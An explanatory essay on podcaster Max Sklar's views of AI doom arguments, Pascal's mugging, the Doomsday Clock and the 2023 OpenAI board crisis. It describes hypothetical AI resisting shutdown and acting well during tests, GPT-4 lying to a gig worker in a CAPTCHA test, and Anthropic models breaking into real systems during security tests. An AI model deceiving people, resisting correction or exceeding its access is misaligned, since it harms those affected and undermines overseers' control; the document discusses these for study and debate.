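# Max Sklar on AI doom arguments and existential risk

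## Sklar, the podcast and the argument that AI could end humanity

Max Sklar is a New York software engineer who specialises in machine learning and hosts The Local Maximum, a podcast about technology, probability and current events. In news updates and conversations on the show, he has occasionally discussed existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The best-known case for taking that risk seriously is the doom argument, which holds that AI much more capable than people would probably have goals that conflict with human survival, and that it would prevail. Its most prominent advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on the problem since long before ChatGPT.

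### Foursquare, Bayes and the podcast

Sklar joined Foursquare, the company behind a city-guide app, in May 2011. According to his *2018 CV*, he built the first version of its venue ratings in 2012 with an algorithm he wrote himself, a variant of logistic regression, which is a standard way of turning a weighted set of clues into a probability. In 2015 he volunteered as technical architect of Marsbot. This was a phone assistant that, as he explained in *Marsbot and Chatbots*, learned where its owner went and what they liked while asking them for very little. Someone who walked into a café might get a text about the best thing to order. He has a computer science degree from Yale and a master's in information systems from New York University, where one of his professors was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of image recognition who later became a leading critic of the doom argument. (Nobody should infer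 the student's views from the teacher's.)

Sklar was drawn to Bayesian methods because recommending places often means guessing from little data, according to his QCon New York speaker biography, *Max Sklar, Machine Learning Engineer, Foursquare*. He later taught a course on Bayesian thinking at a data science summer school in Lviv, Ukraine. In a September 2020 interview, he said he used the podcast to "evangelize" Bayesian probability as the basis for working out what is likely to be true.

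In Bayesian inference, you change the probability of a claim in proportion to how well it predicted the evidence. Suppose that one new café in five is excellent. That 20 percent is the prior, the probability you give a claim before counting the evidence in question. Suppose also that 90 percent of visitors rave about an excellent café and 30 percent rave about an ordinary one. Out of 100 new cafés, the first visitor would rave about 18 of the 20 excellent ones and 24 of the 80 ordinary ones. So if the first visitor to a new café raves about it, the chance that it is excellent rises to 18 in 42, or about 43 percent.

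You can use the probability to make a decision by calculating the expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a detour to an excellent café is worth $10 to you, and a detour to an ordinary one costs you $5 in wasted time. The detour's expected value was minus $2 before the review and is about $1.43 after it, so you go.

Foursquare could check its guesses against a great many real visits, but there is no record of past superintelligences to check AI risk estimates against. Those estimates therefore depend much more on the prior, and two careful people who start far apart may find little evidence that brings them together. Expected value is also hard to use here, because a loss as large as extinction can dominate the calculation even at a tiny probability. Philosophers discuss an extreme form of this problem as Pascal's mugging, a term Sklar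 used in the title of a March 2023 episode.

He started the podcast in 2018 and named it after the local maximum, the top of a hill that is lower than another hill nearby. An algorithm that only climbs will get stuck there, and Sklar thinks people and companies do too. The name is also a pun on his own name and his work with location data. Aaron Bell, the regular co-host, is an aerospace systems engineer who works on networks for safety-critical systems. Sklar also interviews founders, engineers and authors, whose opinions on AI are their own.

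The show came out roughly weekly for most of its run. Play Podcasts' *The Local Maximum with Max Sklar* lists 330 episodes and about 260 hours of audio. Episodes became less frequent in 2024 and stopped that December. In episode 328, "Restarting the Local Maximum", released on 1 September 2025, Sklar and Bell talked about reading habits, Sklar's teaching and his new company, Hopscotch Labs. Nine months later, it was still the newest episode on the list.

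### The doom argument in four premises

Yudkowsky put his case to a wide audience in early 2023 on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had planned to talk about ChatGPT and ended up recording a warning to listeners at the front of the episode. ChatGPT itself did not worry Yudkowsky. In the *Full Transcript* he rates the danger from it at zero, because it was not smart enough to do anything really wrong. His argument concerns its successors, and it rests on four premises:

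1. Machines can far surpass people in intellectual ability.
2. High capability does not bring human-friendly goals with it.
3. Most goals give a reason to gain resources and resist interference.
4. Alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend, has to work on the first critical try.

Premise 1 concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. This goes well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Yudkowsky explained superintelligence to the Bankless hosts by comparing it to the stock market. For a share picked at random, today's price is at least as good a forecast of next week's price as any you could make. The market makes mistakes, but you cannot reliably tell where they are. Chess engines have the same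 advantage over people in choosing actions. If you prefer a different move to the one played by Stockfish, a leading engine, you are almost certainly wrong. A superintelligence would have that advantage over all of humanity, on every kind of problem.

Yudkowsky's most obvious candidate for how a machine would get there is an AI that can write the next AI, with each generation speeding up the one that follows. He then described how an AI might kill everyone. It emails instructions to a laboratory that makes DNA and proteins to order, pays an unwary person to mix what arrives in the post, and so obtains microscopic machines that multiply on sunlight and air. A few days later everyone dies in the same second. No one has built anything like those machines, but Yudkowsky offered the scenario only as what a mind about as clever as his own might come up with, and added that a smarter one might find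 a better way. A more serious objection concerns the chess comparison. Stockfish plays on a small board with fixed rules and can practise there freely, whereas in the outside world even a brilliant planner has to run experiments, wait for deliveries and depend on other people.

Skill at chess does not make Stockfish care about anything besides chess, and premise 2 extends the point to skill in general. Developers train a model by reinforcing outputs that score well, and many different inner aims could produce the same scores. Evolution is the usual comparison. It selected people for leaving descendants, and people went on to invent contraception. Optimists answer that language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing and may absorb human values along with the grammar. Yudkowsky's side replies that predicting what a kind person would write is a different thing from being kind.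 I suspect

 is about as strong a phrase as either side has earned on this point, since nobody can yet read a model's aims off its internals with much confidence.

Premise 3 does not require the AI to be malicious. Energy, computing hardware and money are useful for almost any purpose, and a machine cannot achieve its purposes while it is switched off. An AI with a long-range goal therefore has a reason to acquire these resources and prevent anyone from switching it off, whatever the goal is. The premise is strongest for systems that pursue distant goals persistently, since a program that answers one question and stops has little use for more resources.

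Premise 4 is about the order of events. Engineers normally learn from failure, so when a bridge falls down, they build the next one better. The first AI strong enough to kill everyone is a critical try, because if its goals are wrong, nobody will be left to build a better one. People who expect gradual progress answer that developers will have years of practice on weaker systems, whose failures they can survive. Yudkowsky doubts that this practice will carry over, since a system clever enough to be dangerous may also be clever enough to behave well during tests.

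Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They emphasized premise 2, arguing that companies grow modern AI through training and do not choose its motives line by line. Soares discussed the book on another podcast, Clearer Thinking, where he also covered the evolution comparison and how an AI can seem helpful while having unintended motives.

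A Bayesian can assign each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply the probabilities. Someone who gives each of the four premises 80 percent gets about 41 percent for the whole chain, while someone who gives each 50 percent gets about 6 percent. Moderate disagreements about the premises become a large disagreement about the conclusion. Yudkowsky distrusts this method because he thinks people who split a claim into stages tend to give each stage too low a probability, then mistake the small product for a real finding.

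### What Sklar said about AI before 2023

On the about page of The Local Maximum, Sklar writes that the world is on the cusp of big changes from automated cars and trucks and cryptocurrency networks. He then turns to "narrow AI vs general AI" and writes that the AI we have is narrow, though "really really smart". Narrow AI is good at one kind of task, such as catching spam. General AI would handle the range of tasks that a person can.

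GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, blurred that line. Sklar devoted much of an August 2020 episode of The Local Maximum, *AI Breakthrough & Understanding “Understanding”*, to the model, and found it hard to say whether it was a parlor trick or real intelligence. He reasoned that a program can get grammar right from rules, but has to learn about the world to predict text extremely well. When he gave a GPT-3 tool a paragraph about the podcast's name to simplify, it returned a longer one with a new analogy about a factory worker who has the best job in a small town. Sklar wondered whether it was copying from a larger database, and then whether that mattered, given that human brains may do something similar. He also remarked that if he had OpenAI's money, he might want to try to build the first human-level system himself, which suggests he didn't think the project was likely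 to kill everyone.

The following month an interviewer asked Sklar where he stood between optimism and pessimism, in a question that covered consciousness, superintelligence and a "singularity" that could turn out very good or very bad. "Cautiously optimistic," he said. He looked forward to AI in farming, education and medicine, and above all to self-driving cars. The downsides he listed were about privacy, such as software that might identify an anonymous author by writing style. His answer did not address superintelligence. Earlier in the conversation he had said of AI that "we're only at narrow and we will be for quite some time". That remark bears on when premise 1 might come true, but leaves open whether machines can eventually far surpass people.

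Another of Sklar's answers comes closer to the doom argument, although he was talking about chatbots. Asked to reassure people who dislike bots, he said it was "in the hands of the person building it" whether a bot turned out to be a good guy or a bad guy. That was plainly right for Marsbot. If premises 2 and 4 are true, it will not be right for a superintelligence, because on Yudkowsky's account the builders would not know what goals they had given it and could not correct a mistake. Sklar was more guarded about spam, which he called an adversarial problem because spammers get better at gaming a filter as the filter improves.

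### "Slightly conscious" networks

In February 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on Twitter that "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious". Other researchers immediately objected, as Al-Sibai reported in *Researchers Furious Over Claim That AI Is Already Conscious*. Sklar discussed the dispute in episode 213, "Artificial Consciousness Controversy".

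In a later aside, in episode 306 of The Local Maximum, *Spotify Shrinks, OpenAI Returns, and Household Robots Emerge* (December 2023), Sklar recalled Sutskever as having said that OpenAI's work was "a little bit conscious". He paraphrased the remark twice, first with a "maybe" and then without, and called the idea "ridiculous" right after the second version. He added that Sutskever obviously knew how to build the technology, whatever one made of the tweet.

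Sklar's reasons for this verdict appear in the 2020 interview. He said that people have a subjective experience of the world, while in a machine things are "just happening internally". He had trouble believing the philosophers who call subjective experience an illusion. He also said he had yet to hear an explanation of consciousness from anyone who seemed to understand it. That is a little at odds with calling Sutskever's suggestion ridiculous, because if nobody understands what consciousness is, a confident answer either way is hard to support.

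Even if Sklar is right that no machine has ever felt anything, that does not affect any of the four premises of the doom argument. They concern what a system can do, what its goals are and whether anyone can correct it. A "goal" in this sense is only a result that the system's actions reliably bring about. Stockfish has the goal of winning at chess in this sense, though no one supposes that it enjoys winning.

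Consciousness could still matter indirectly. If some important abilities depend on it, machines without it would be limited in what they could do, which would cast doubt on premise 1. Sklar's position gives this objection little support. In 2020 he put intelligence and consciousness "in two different buckets" and said that a thing could possibly be intelligent without being conscious.

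## Spring 2023: Pascal's mugging, the Doomsday Clock and the AGI debate

About two weeks after Yudkowsky's Bankless interview, Sklar released Local Maximum episode 268, "Pascal's Mugging, Doomsday Clocks, and the AGI Debate" (7 March 2023). He returned to the subject with Bell that July in an episode on Yudkowsky's arguments. The episodes' titles and descriptions give the topics but not Sklar's conclusions, so it is unclear which of the four premises he accepted that year. Comparing AI risk to Pascal's mugging is common, though, and readers can test the comparison without knowing which side he took.

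### A stranger asks for five dollars

Yudkowsky introduced the term in a 2007 blog post called *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. You don't believe him, but you can't put the probability at exactly zero, because then no evidence could ever raise it. Once it is above zero, he can make the expected value of paying as large as he likes by threatening more people. The name refers to Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven was enough reason to live as a believer. The mugging leads to the same kind of conclusion with finite numbers.

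Suppose the stranger says that 10^15 lives are at stake, and you think there is one chance in a trillion that paying him will save them. The expected value of paying is 1,000 lives. A very good charity saves a life for roughly $5,000, so a five-dollar donation saves about a thousandth of a life, and the stranger's offer looks a million times better. If you decide that one in a trillion was too generous and cut it to one in 10^18, the expected value falls to a thousandth of a life, but the stranger can bring it back to 1,000 by raising his claim to 10^21 lives.

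The probability falls as the claim gets wilder, but perhaps not fast enough. Bayesians often give simpler hypotheses higher priors, and some huge numbers are simple to write down. "10^99" takes no more characters than "10^15" but is 10^84 times larger. Yudkowsky's stranger used 3↑↑↑↑3, in a notation where each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger than that.

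*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, separates a flaw in how the victim forms beliefs from the problem of what to do about unlikely events with very high payoffs. To fix the flaw, Branwen proposes a prior that shrinks in proportion to the size of the promise. If the chance that the stranger can save N lives is at most 1/N, the expected gain is at most N × 1/N, or one life, however large N is. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested a reason for such a rule in 2007. If N people's lives depend on one person's decision, only about one person in N can be the decider, so anyone should start out doubting that they are that person.

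Five dollars for one expected life would still be a bargain, so to refuse you also need an ordinary doubt about whether strangers who claim magic powers are telling the truth. If you put the chance that the mugger is telling the truth at one in a million and also apply the 1/N rule, the expected gain is a millionth of a life, however many lives he mentions. The price is then $5 million per expected life, and you can refuse.

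Yudkowsky later objected that a rule this strict can stop you from learning. For a claim about 10^15 lives, evidence can still be enough. If the stranger correctly called 50 fair coin tosses in a row, and you had somehow excluded trickery, the odds in his favour would increase by a factor of 2^50, or about 1.1 × 10^15, bringing a one-in-10^15 claim to roughly even odds. For 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, no evidence you could collect in a lifetime would make a noticeable difference, even if the stranger tore open the sky in front of you. That seems too strict, and philosophers still disagree about what should replace the rule.

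### How AI risk differs from the mugging

Arguments about AI risk partly resemble the mugging. In both, someone describes an enormous loss, supports it with reasoning that you can't fully check, and asks for money or effort now. But the stranger can claim that any number of lives are at stake, while the world has about 8 billion people no matter who is talking. Some advocates also count future generations, which does let them choose larger numbers. The 1/N rule applies to the chance that one particular person holds everyone's fate in their hands. It doesn't make the catastrophe itself unlikely, just as an asteroid is no less likely to hit the Earth because 8 billion people live on it.

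The probabilities people quote for AI catastrophe are also far from tiny. In a 2023 podcast interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Yudkowsky complained in 2009 that people who hear of a vast payoff tend to assume the probability must be minute and dismiss the argument as another Pascal's wager without checking.

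Bringing the doom argument down to mugging odds takes a lot of confidence. To get one in a trillion from the four premises, you would have to give each one chance in a thousand, assuming the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives premise 1 one chance in a thousand and each of the others 50 percent gets one in 8,000. That is a low estimate by the standards of this debate, but with 8 billion lives at stake, it still means a million expected deaths.

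A sceptic can fairly reply that nobody has measured Amodei's 10 percent either, and that an intuitive estimate mostly reflects how worried the speaker is. I think this reply supports a wide range of estimates, but not one in a trillion, which is also an intuition and requires much more confidence.

Some critics reject the argument at a much earlier step. *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), which the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow also posted on his blog mostlysignssomeportents, begins by denying that AI is intelligent or that current statistical techniques will lead to intelligence. Doctorow calls worry about intelligent AI a distraction at best and a cynical marketing ploy at worst. If he is right about the techniques, premise 1 fails for the AI that companies are actually building, which is enough to show that the risk is small without invoking Pascal. Otherwise the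 comparison to Pascal doesn't help, because it only fits once there is some other reason to think that the probability is tiny. Premise 1 is about what machines can do, so disputing whether to call them intelligent doesn't settle it.

In a better version of the mugging objection, you grant the 10 percent and ask what you personally can do about it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley addressed this version in an April 2026 post, arguing that decisions should depend on the chance that your own action makes the difference, and that this chance isn't negligible either.

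If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and 10,000 people working on the problem would together reduce it to 9 percent, then each person's equal share of that reduction is one in a million. With 8 billion lives at stake, that amounts to 8,000 lives per person on average. People argue in public about the 10 percent, but someone deciding whether to work on the problem needs the one-in-a-million figure. The chance that a single vote decides an election can be even smaller. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated it at about one in 60 million for the 2008 US presidential election, and few people would say that someone who voted because of that chance had fallen for Pascal's mugging.

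The assumed reduction of one percentage point is doubtful. If all 10,000 people together cut the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, each saves 80 expected lives. They might also make things worse. Critics have said this of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers helped develop and that made ChatGPT much easier to sell. Work like that could increase the risk if it speeds up a race between companies.

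Sklar had recently written a pamphlet whose mathematics suits this question, *Relative Probability on Finite Outcome Spaces*. He and Bell discussed it in episode 263, according to the description on Local Maximum's video channel. The pamphlet's basic quantity is how many times more likely one outcome is than another. Applying this to AI safety means asking how much more likely a project is to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. If the chances are two in a million and one in a million, the net effect is 8,000 expected lives saved. If they are equal, the net effect is zero, even if the overall risk is 10 percent.

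You can try the same thing on the stranger. Perhaps he has magic powers but is testing whether you give in to threats, and will kill everyone if you pay. If that is exactly as likely as his own story, the two cancel and you keep the five dollars. But they have to cancel exactly. With 10^15 lives and one chance in a trillion, if his version is even one part in a thousand more likely, paying saves one more life in expectation than refusing, and he can make up for a smaller difference by naming a larger number. For an AI project, the stakes are fixed and you can look at what the project does, so you at least have something to argue about.

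### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock, the second item in Sklar's title, is a way of talking about catastrophe without probabilities. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine and nonprofit that veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, has published it since 1947. Midnight stands for humanity destroying itself with its own technology. The Clock began at seven minutes to midnight and reached its safest setting, 17 minutes, in 1991, as the Cold War was ending. When Sklar recorded episode 268, the Bulletin had just moved it to 90 seconds, mainly because of the war in Ukraine.

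A panel of experts called the Science and Security Board sets the time. They ask whether the world is safer or in more danger than it was a year ago, and how it compares with the rest of the Clock's history. They have no formula for converting their answers into seconds. The Bulletin didn't move the Clock during the Cuban missile crisis, probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war, because the crisis ended before they could reset it.

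The Doomsday Clock is hard for a Bayesian to use because nobody can say what probability 90 seconds stands for or what would show the setting to be wrong. You also can't calculate an expected value from it. It is probably best read as a warning from people who know a lot about the subject.

The Bulletin counts AI among the major threats, but not as the main one. It moved the Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026, and *The End Will Be Hallucinated*, a humorous newsletter piece from New York Cartoons, quotes the reasons as "dangerous trends in nuclear risk, climate change, disruptive technologies like AI, and biosecurity". Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, interviewed Daniel Holz, the physicist who chairs the board. Shapira agreed that doom seems close, but wanted to know why the people who set the Clock don't emphasize rogue AI as the most urgent and irreversible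 danger.

Part of that disagreement is about whether to rank risks by likelihood or by permanence. Thousands of nuclear weapons already exist, and a war could start at any time. It could kill billions of people and still leave survivors who rebuild. Yudkowsky's scenario leaves no survivors, so someone who cares most about permanence could rank AI first even while thinking nuclear war is more likely.

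The evidence also differs, as Sklar's own material helps to show. His "probability distribution of the week" in episode 270 was the exponential distribution, which describes how long you wait for an event that has the same chance of happening in every unit of time. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 77 years ago, in 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year since then, the chance of avoiding one until now would be about 46 percent. At 5 percent a year, it would be about 2 percent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against the higher figure but weak evidence against the lower one. This is only a rough check, because the real risk has surely gone up and down. The years before anyone builds a superintelligence are about as informative about its risk as the years before 1945 are about the risk from the atomic bomb.

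It is unclear where Sklar would put AI on such a list. In episode 306 of The Local Maximum, that December, he worried that mathematical advances could break encryption and endanger banks and international security, but didn't compare this with nuclear war or any other catastrophe.

### GPT-4, the pause letter and a return to Yudkowsky

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, a week after episode 268. The company had earlier let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test whether the model could gather resources and copy itself, which bears directly on premise 3. The model couldn't do so effectively, but in one test it asked a gig worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. This showed that a language model could lie to a stranger to complete a task, though it was a small deception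 in an artificial setting and far from resisting shutdown.

Sklar covered the release of GPT-4 in episode 270, "Exciting and Terrifying: NYT Podcast Trashing, GPT4, and Bank Runs", on 21 March. The episode also dealt with the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which had frightened much of the technology industry that month, and the episode description doesn't specify whether "terrifying" refers to the collapse or to AI. The description opens with a New York Times article about the "podcast bro" and says of GPT-4 only that it arrived months after ChatGPT had shaken the world of AI.

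The best-known call for a pause came a day later. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Supporters wanted to give safety research and regulation time to catch up. Opponents answered that less careful developers would use the pause to catch up, and that the dangers described in the letter were speculative. Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought the proposal didn't go far enough. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite worldwide halt. This follows naturally from premise 4, because if the first serious failure kills everyone, a six-month pause is useful only if researchers can solve alignment in that time.

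Sklar's episode 273, dated 12 April, was titled "Stop Making AI Boring". The title could be a complaint about dull products, dull press coverage or cautious companies, so it does not show where he stood in the pause debate.

By the summer, extinction had become a respectable topic. In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In Local Maximum episode 288, "Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat to Humanity?", released on 25 July, Sklar and Bell discussed the arguments of Yudkowsky and other AI researchers about "existential threats". The show's description puts that phrase in quotation marks, which may signal scepticism or just show that it is borrowed.

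The two hosts ended with predictions, as they had in their New Year episode on generative AI and self-driving cars. Predictions about extinction are hard to score. Suppose one person gives it a 10 percent chance within ten years and another gives it 1 percent. If humanity survives the decade, they had given that outcome 90 and 99 percent, so the result favours the second person by a factor of only 1.1. Predictions about intermediate steps, such as whether models will learn to behave better when a situation looks like a test, are more useful because people can check them within a few years and they bear on premises 2 and 4.

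## November 2023 to today: OpenAI, hype and the singularity

On 17 November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of the six directors did it, apparently over Google Meet, according to a timeline in the newsletter Read Max. Fortune (2023) quoted their explanation that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Within a week Altman was chief executive again and three of those four directors had lost their board seats.

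OpenAI was unusual in that a nonprofit board controlled the business and owed its duty to humanity, not to investors. The board could therefore, in principle, stop a project it thought too dangerous, and many people wondered whether it had just tried to do so.

### The firing

Sklar released episode 304, "OpenAI Fails to Align", on 21 November, before OpenAI announced Altman's return. The description on the podcast app Metacast lists three possible explanations for the firing, without choosing between them: AI alignment, personality clashes and "oddball Corporate governance".

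The alignment explanation had some support at the time. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, told staff that the board was doing its duty to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that some employees took this to mean Altman had been moving too fast. But Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees the decision had nothing to do with safety practices, and Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days, denied that a specific disagreement on safety was behind it. Neither man had been on the board when it voted.

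Later accounts mostly concern trust. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, describes directors who came to distrust Altman but could not persuade the staff. One of their complaints was that Altman had told them a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three new features, but a director later found that it had approved only one. A board that has to judge whether a product is safe depends on what the chief executive tells it, so trust and safety are hard to separate here.

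By 6 December, when Sklar released episode 306 of The Local Maximum, the press had more details. He read out a Business Insider account of Altman's quarrel with Helen Toner, a director who had co-written a paper that seemed to criticise OpenAI for stoking AI hype. (According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Altman also thought the paper was too kind to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff.) Altman then reportedly sounded out other directors about replacing her and misled some of them about what the others had said.

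Sklar said that this kind of manoeuvre annoys him at work, but that it was mild compared with some of what Steve Jobs did, and maybe not a good reason to remove a chief executive. He would rather have slippery operators than the industry's recent frauds, such as Sam Bankman-Fried and Elizabeth Holmes. He thought Altman had "absolutely" earned the job.

The staff impressed Sklar more. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Sklar had never seen anything like it, and thought the employees almost had a bigger stake in the company than the board did.

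He told this as a story about power at work, but it also matters for AI safety. If the directors had fired Altman to stop a dangerous project, the same letter would probably have worked. If it hadn't, the staff could have continued the project at Microsoft. This is a reason to doubt that people will stop if AI starts to look dangerous. In November 2023 the people with the formal power to stop OpenAI used it, for whatever reason, and had to back down within days.

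### Q* and the hype around it

On 22 November Anna Tong, Jeffrey Dastin and Krystal Hu of Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a powerful discovery. Their sources said the letter warned that the discovery could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one. The blogger plawiuk (2023) reposted the Reuters story.

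The rumour was about Q* (pronounced "Q star"), a model that could reportedly solve grade-school maths problems. The name encouraged speculation because in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, Q* usually denotes the expected total reward of taking an action now and making the best possible choices afterwards. A system that could calculate this for real-world actions would be extremely good at planning.

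Sklar told the story humorously, with the board and the employees all saying "Oh my God". He read a line from a Medium post saying that the breakthrough "could threaten humanity if not properly managed", and noted that the post was from the "speculatory bubble" around the firing. He took Q* to be a model for doing mathematics, based on an article in *MIT Technology Review*. He had taken a class on automated deduction at NYU and found the model very interesting, but "hardly Artificial General Intelligence".

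He then quoted a tweet by Pedro Domingos, an AI researcher who wrote *The Master Algorithm*. Domingos summed up OpenAI's history as "more and more hype about less and less", ending with the claim that Q* was AGI. Sklar partly agreed, but said that OpenAI still had "an incredible product with incredible technology" and that people always feel an urge to hype things up.

That seems about right as Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a laboratory talks up a breakthrough 90 percent of the time when it has one and 60 percent of the time when it doesn't. If you had thought a real breakthrough was 10 percent likely, the talk should raise your estimate to about 14 percent. So you learn little from the announcements of a company known for hype, but the hype doesn't show that it has nothing. The reported letter was also a private warning to directors, which makes it less likely to have been marketing. But hardly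 anyone had seen it, which weakened it as evidence.

In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the Q* project Strawberry. That September the company released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Sklar was right that Q* wasn't AGI, but the researchers who got excited about grade-school arithmetic had noticed something important, since models that reason this way soon became very good at much harder mathematics.

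### A forecast about mathematics

Computers have proved theorems for decades, but Sklar explained that algorithms and random searching have limits. If each step of a proof offers 10 plausible moves, a 30-step proof has 10^30 possible paths, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 30 trillion years. Mathematicians can find proofs because they have a feeling for which moves are worth trying. Sklar called this creativity, planning and intuition, and thought that language models would be "great collaborators" in supplying it. A model can propose steps, and a program called a proof checker can test each one against the rules of logic and reject any that break them.

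He then predicted that AI would solve a string of problems that people can't, though he said some of today's hardest problems have no solution at all. It would probably happen very soon, "but very soon in mathematics is 20 years". He tried to think of a result with practical applications and came up with the Riemann hypothesis, though he wished he knew more about its uses. He hoped it wouldn't break encryption, which online banking and security depend on.

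Sklar and Bell also review their old predictions. In episode 302, that October, they had picked the best and worst from earlier years.

The mathematics took much less than 20 years. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, along with a version for the proof checker Lean, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room you need to turn a needle around, in every dimension. People had proved it in three dimensions only the year before. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, just under three years after Sklar brought it up.

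If he meant "within 20 years", he was right. If 20 years was his median, and we assume the same chance every year, he was giving success within three years about a 10 percent chance. Someone with a median of three years was giving it 50 percent, so the outcome favours that person's forecast by a factor of five. His error was significant, though plenty of mathematicians would have done worse.

It is harder to say whether people "can't" solve these problems. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and nobody had proved it in 167 years of trying, but someone might eventually have done so. "Collaborators" also understates what OpenAI's models did for the local smoothing conjecture.

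Sklar's expectation that most of the results would have no practical use has held up well so far. The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers and implies that the number of primes below x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of x. Primes also matter for RSA, a widely used encryption method, which is presumably why Sklar thought of encryption. A 1024-bit RSA key is the product of two primes of about 512 bits each, and anyone who finds those two primes can break it. Roughly one number in 355 of that size is prime, which leaves about 2 × 10^151 candidates. A more accurate count doesn't identify the two that make up a given key. Attackers also didn't need a proof, because if some code-breaking method worked only when the Riemann hypothesis was true, they could have assumed it and tried the method.

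Sklar was still right to worry about encryption, but the trouble came from elsewhere. In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks (Digg, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, November 2026). One lets an attacker bypass older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk. Most current systems use keys of at least 2,048 bits, so this was a problem for old equipment that hasn't been replaced, far from the collapse of banking that Sklar had in mind.

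In the last part of the forecast, according to the transcript, Sklar said that "most of these won't have practical applications and super intelligence for quite a while". He probably meant that superintelligence was some way off. That is still true after three years, since no publicly known system far exceeds the best people in nearly every field, but this part is hard to score because "quite a while" could mean five years or fifty.

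For the doom argument, these results mainly support premise 1, that machines can far surpass people. It is now much harder to argue, as a sceptic could in 2023, that computers beat us at chess because chess is a small closed game, and that research takes creativity. But mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because they can check a proof in seconds and try again a million times. I expect slower progress on anything that needs experiments, though Sklar's 20 years is a warning about such expectations. A faster timetable also gives safety researchers less time to practise on weak systems, which makes premise 4 more worrying.

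Evidence about an AI system's goals has to come from how it behaves, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis reveals nothing about what its author would do with power. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt to hide it. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR tentatively agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July. METR's main reason was that the models weren't capable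 enough, and that reason gets weaker with every release.

### Replacement, and Kurzweil's singularity

In February 2024 Sklar returned to the pace of AI in episode 314, "AI Intensified". He covered video generation, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and the trouble with Google Gemini's image generation. The Play Podcasts description ends with the question "Will we be replaced by AI?", which could refer to jobs or to the human species.

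Gemini's trouble was a small alignment failure. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, and it did so even when a user asked for German soldiers from 1943. The tuning produced images Google didn't want, which is the kind of mistake behind premise 2. Premise 4 is about a mistake that leaves nobody to correct it, but users noticed this one within days, and Google switched off images of people while it worked on a fix.

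That August, Sklar and Bell spent two episodes, 323 and 324, on *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) explains that Kurzweil popularised the term "singularity" in a 2005 book, using it to mean the merging of people and machines as the next stage of evolution.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's forecast that AI will match the whole range of human abilities by 2029. He expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billion times by merging with AI. According to the Publishers Weekly review of his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, they would do this through a brain-computer interface that adds layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. The reviewer called the book a "fanciful prognosis".

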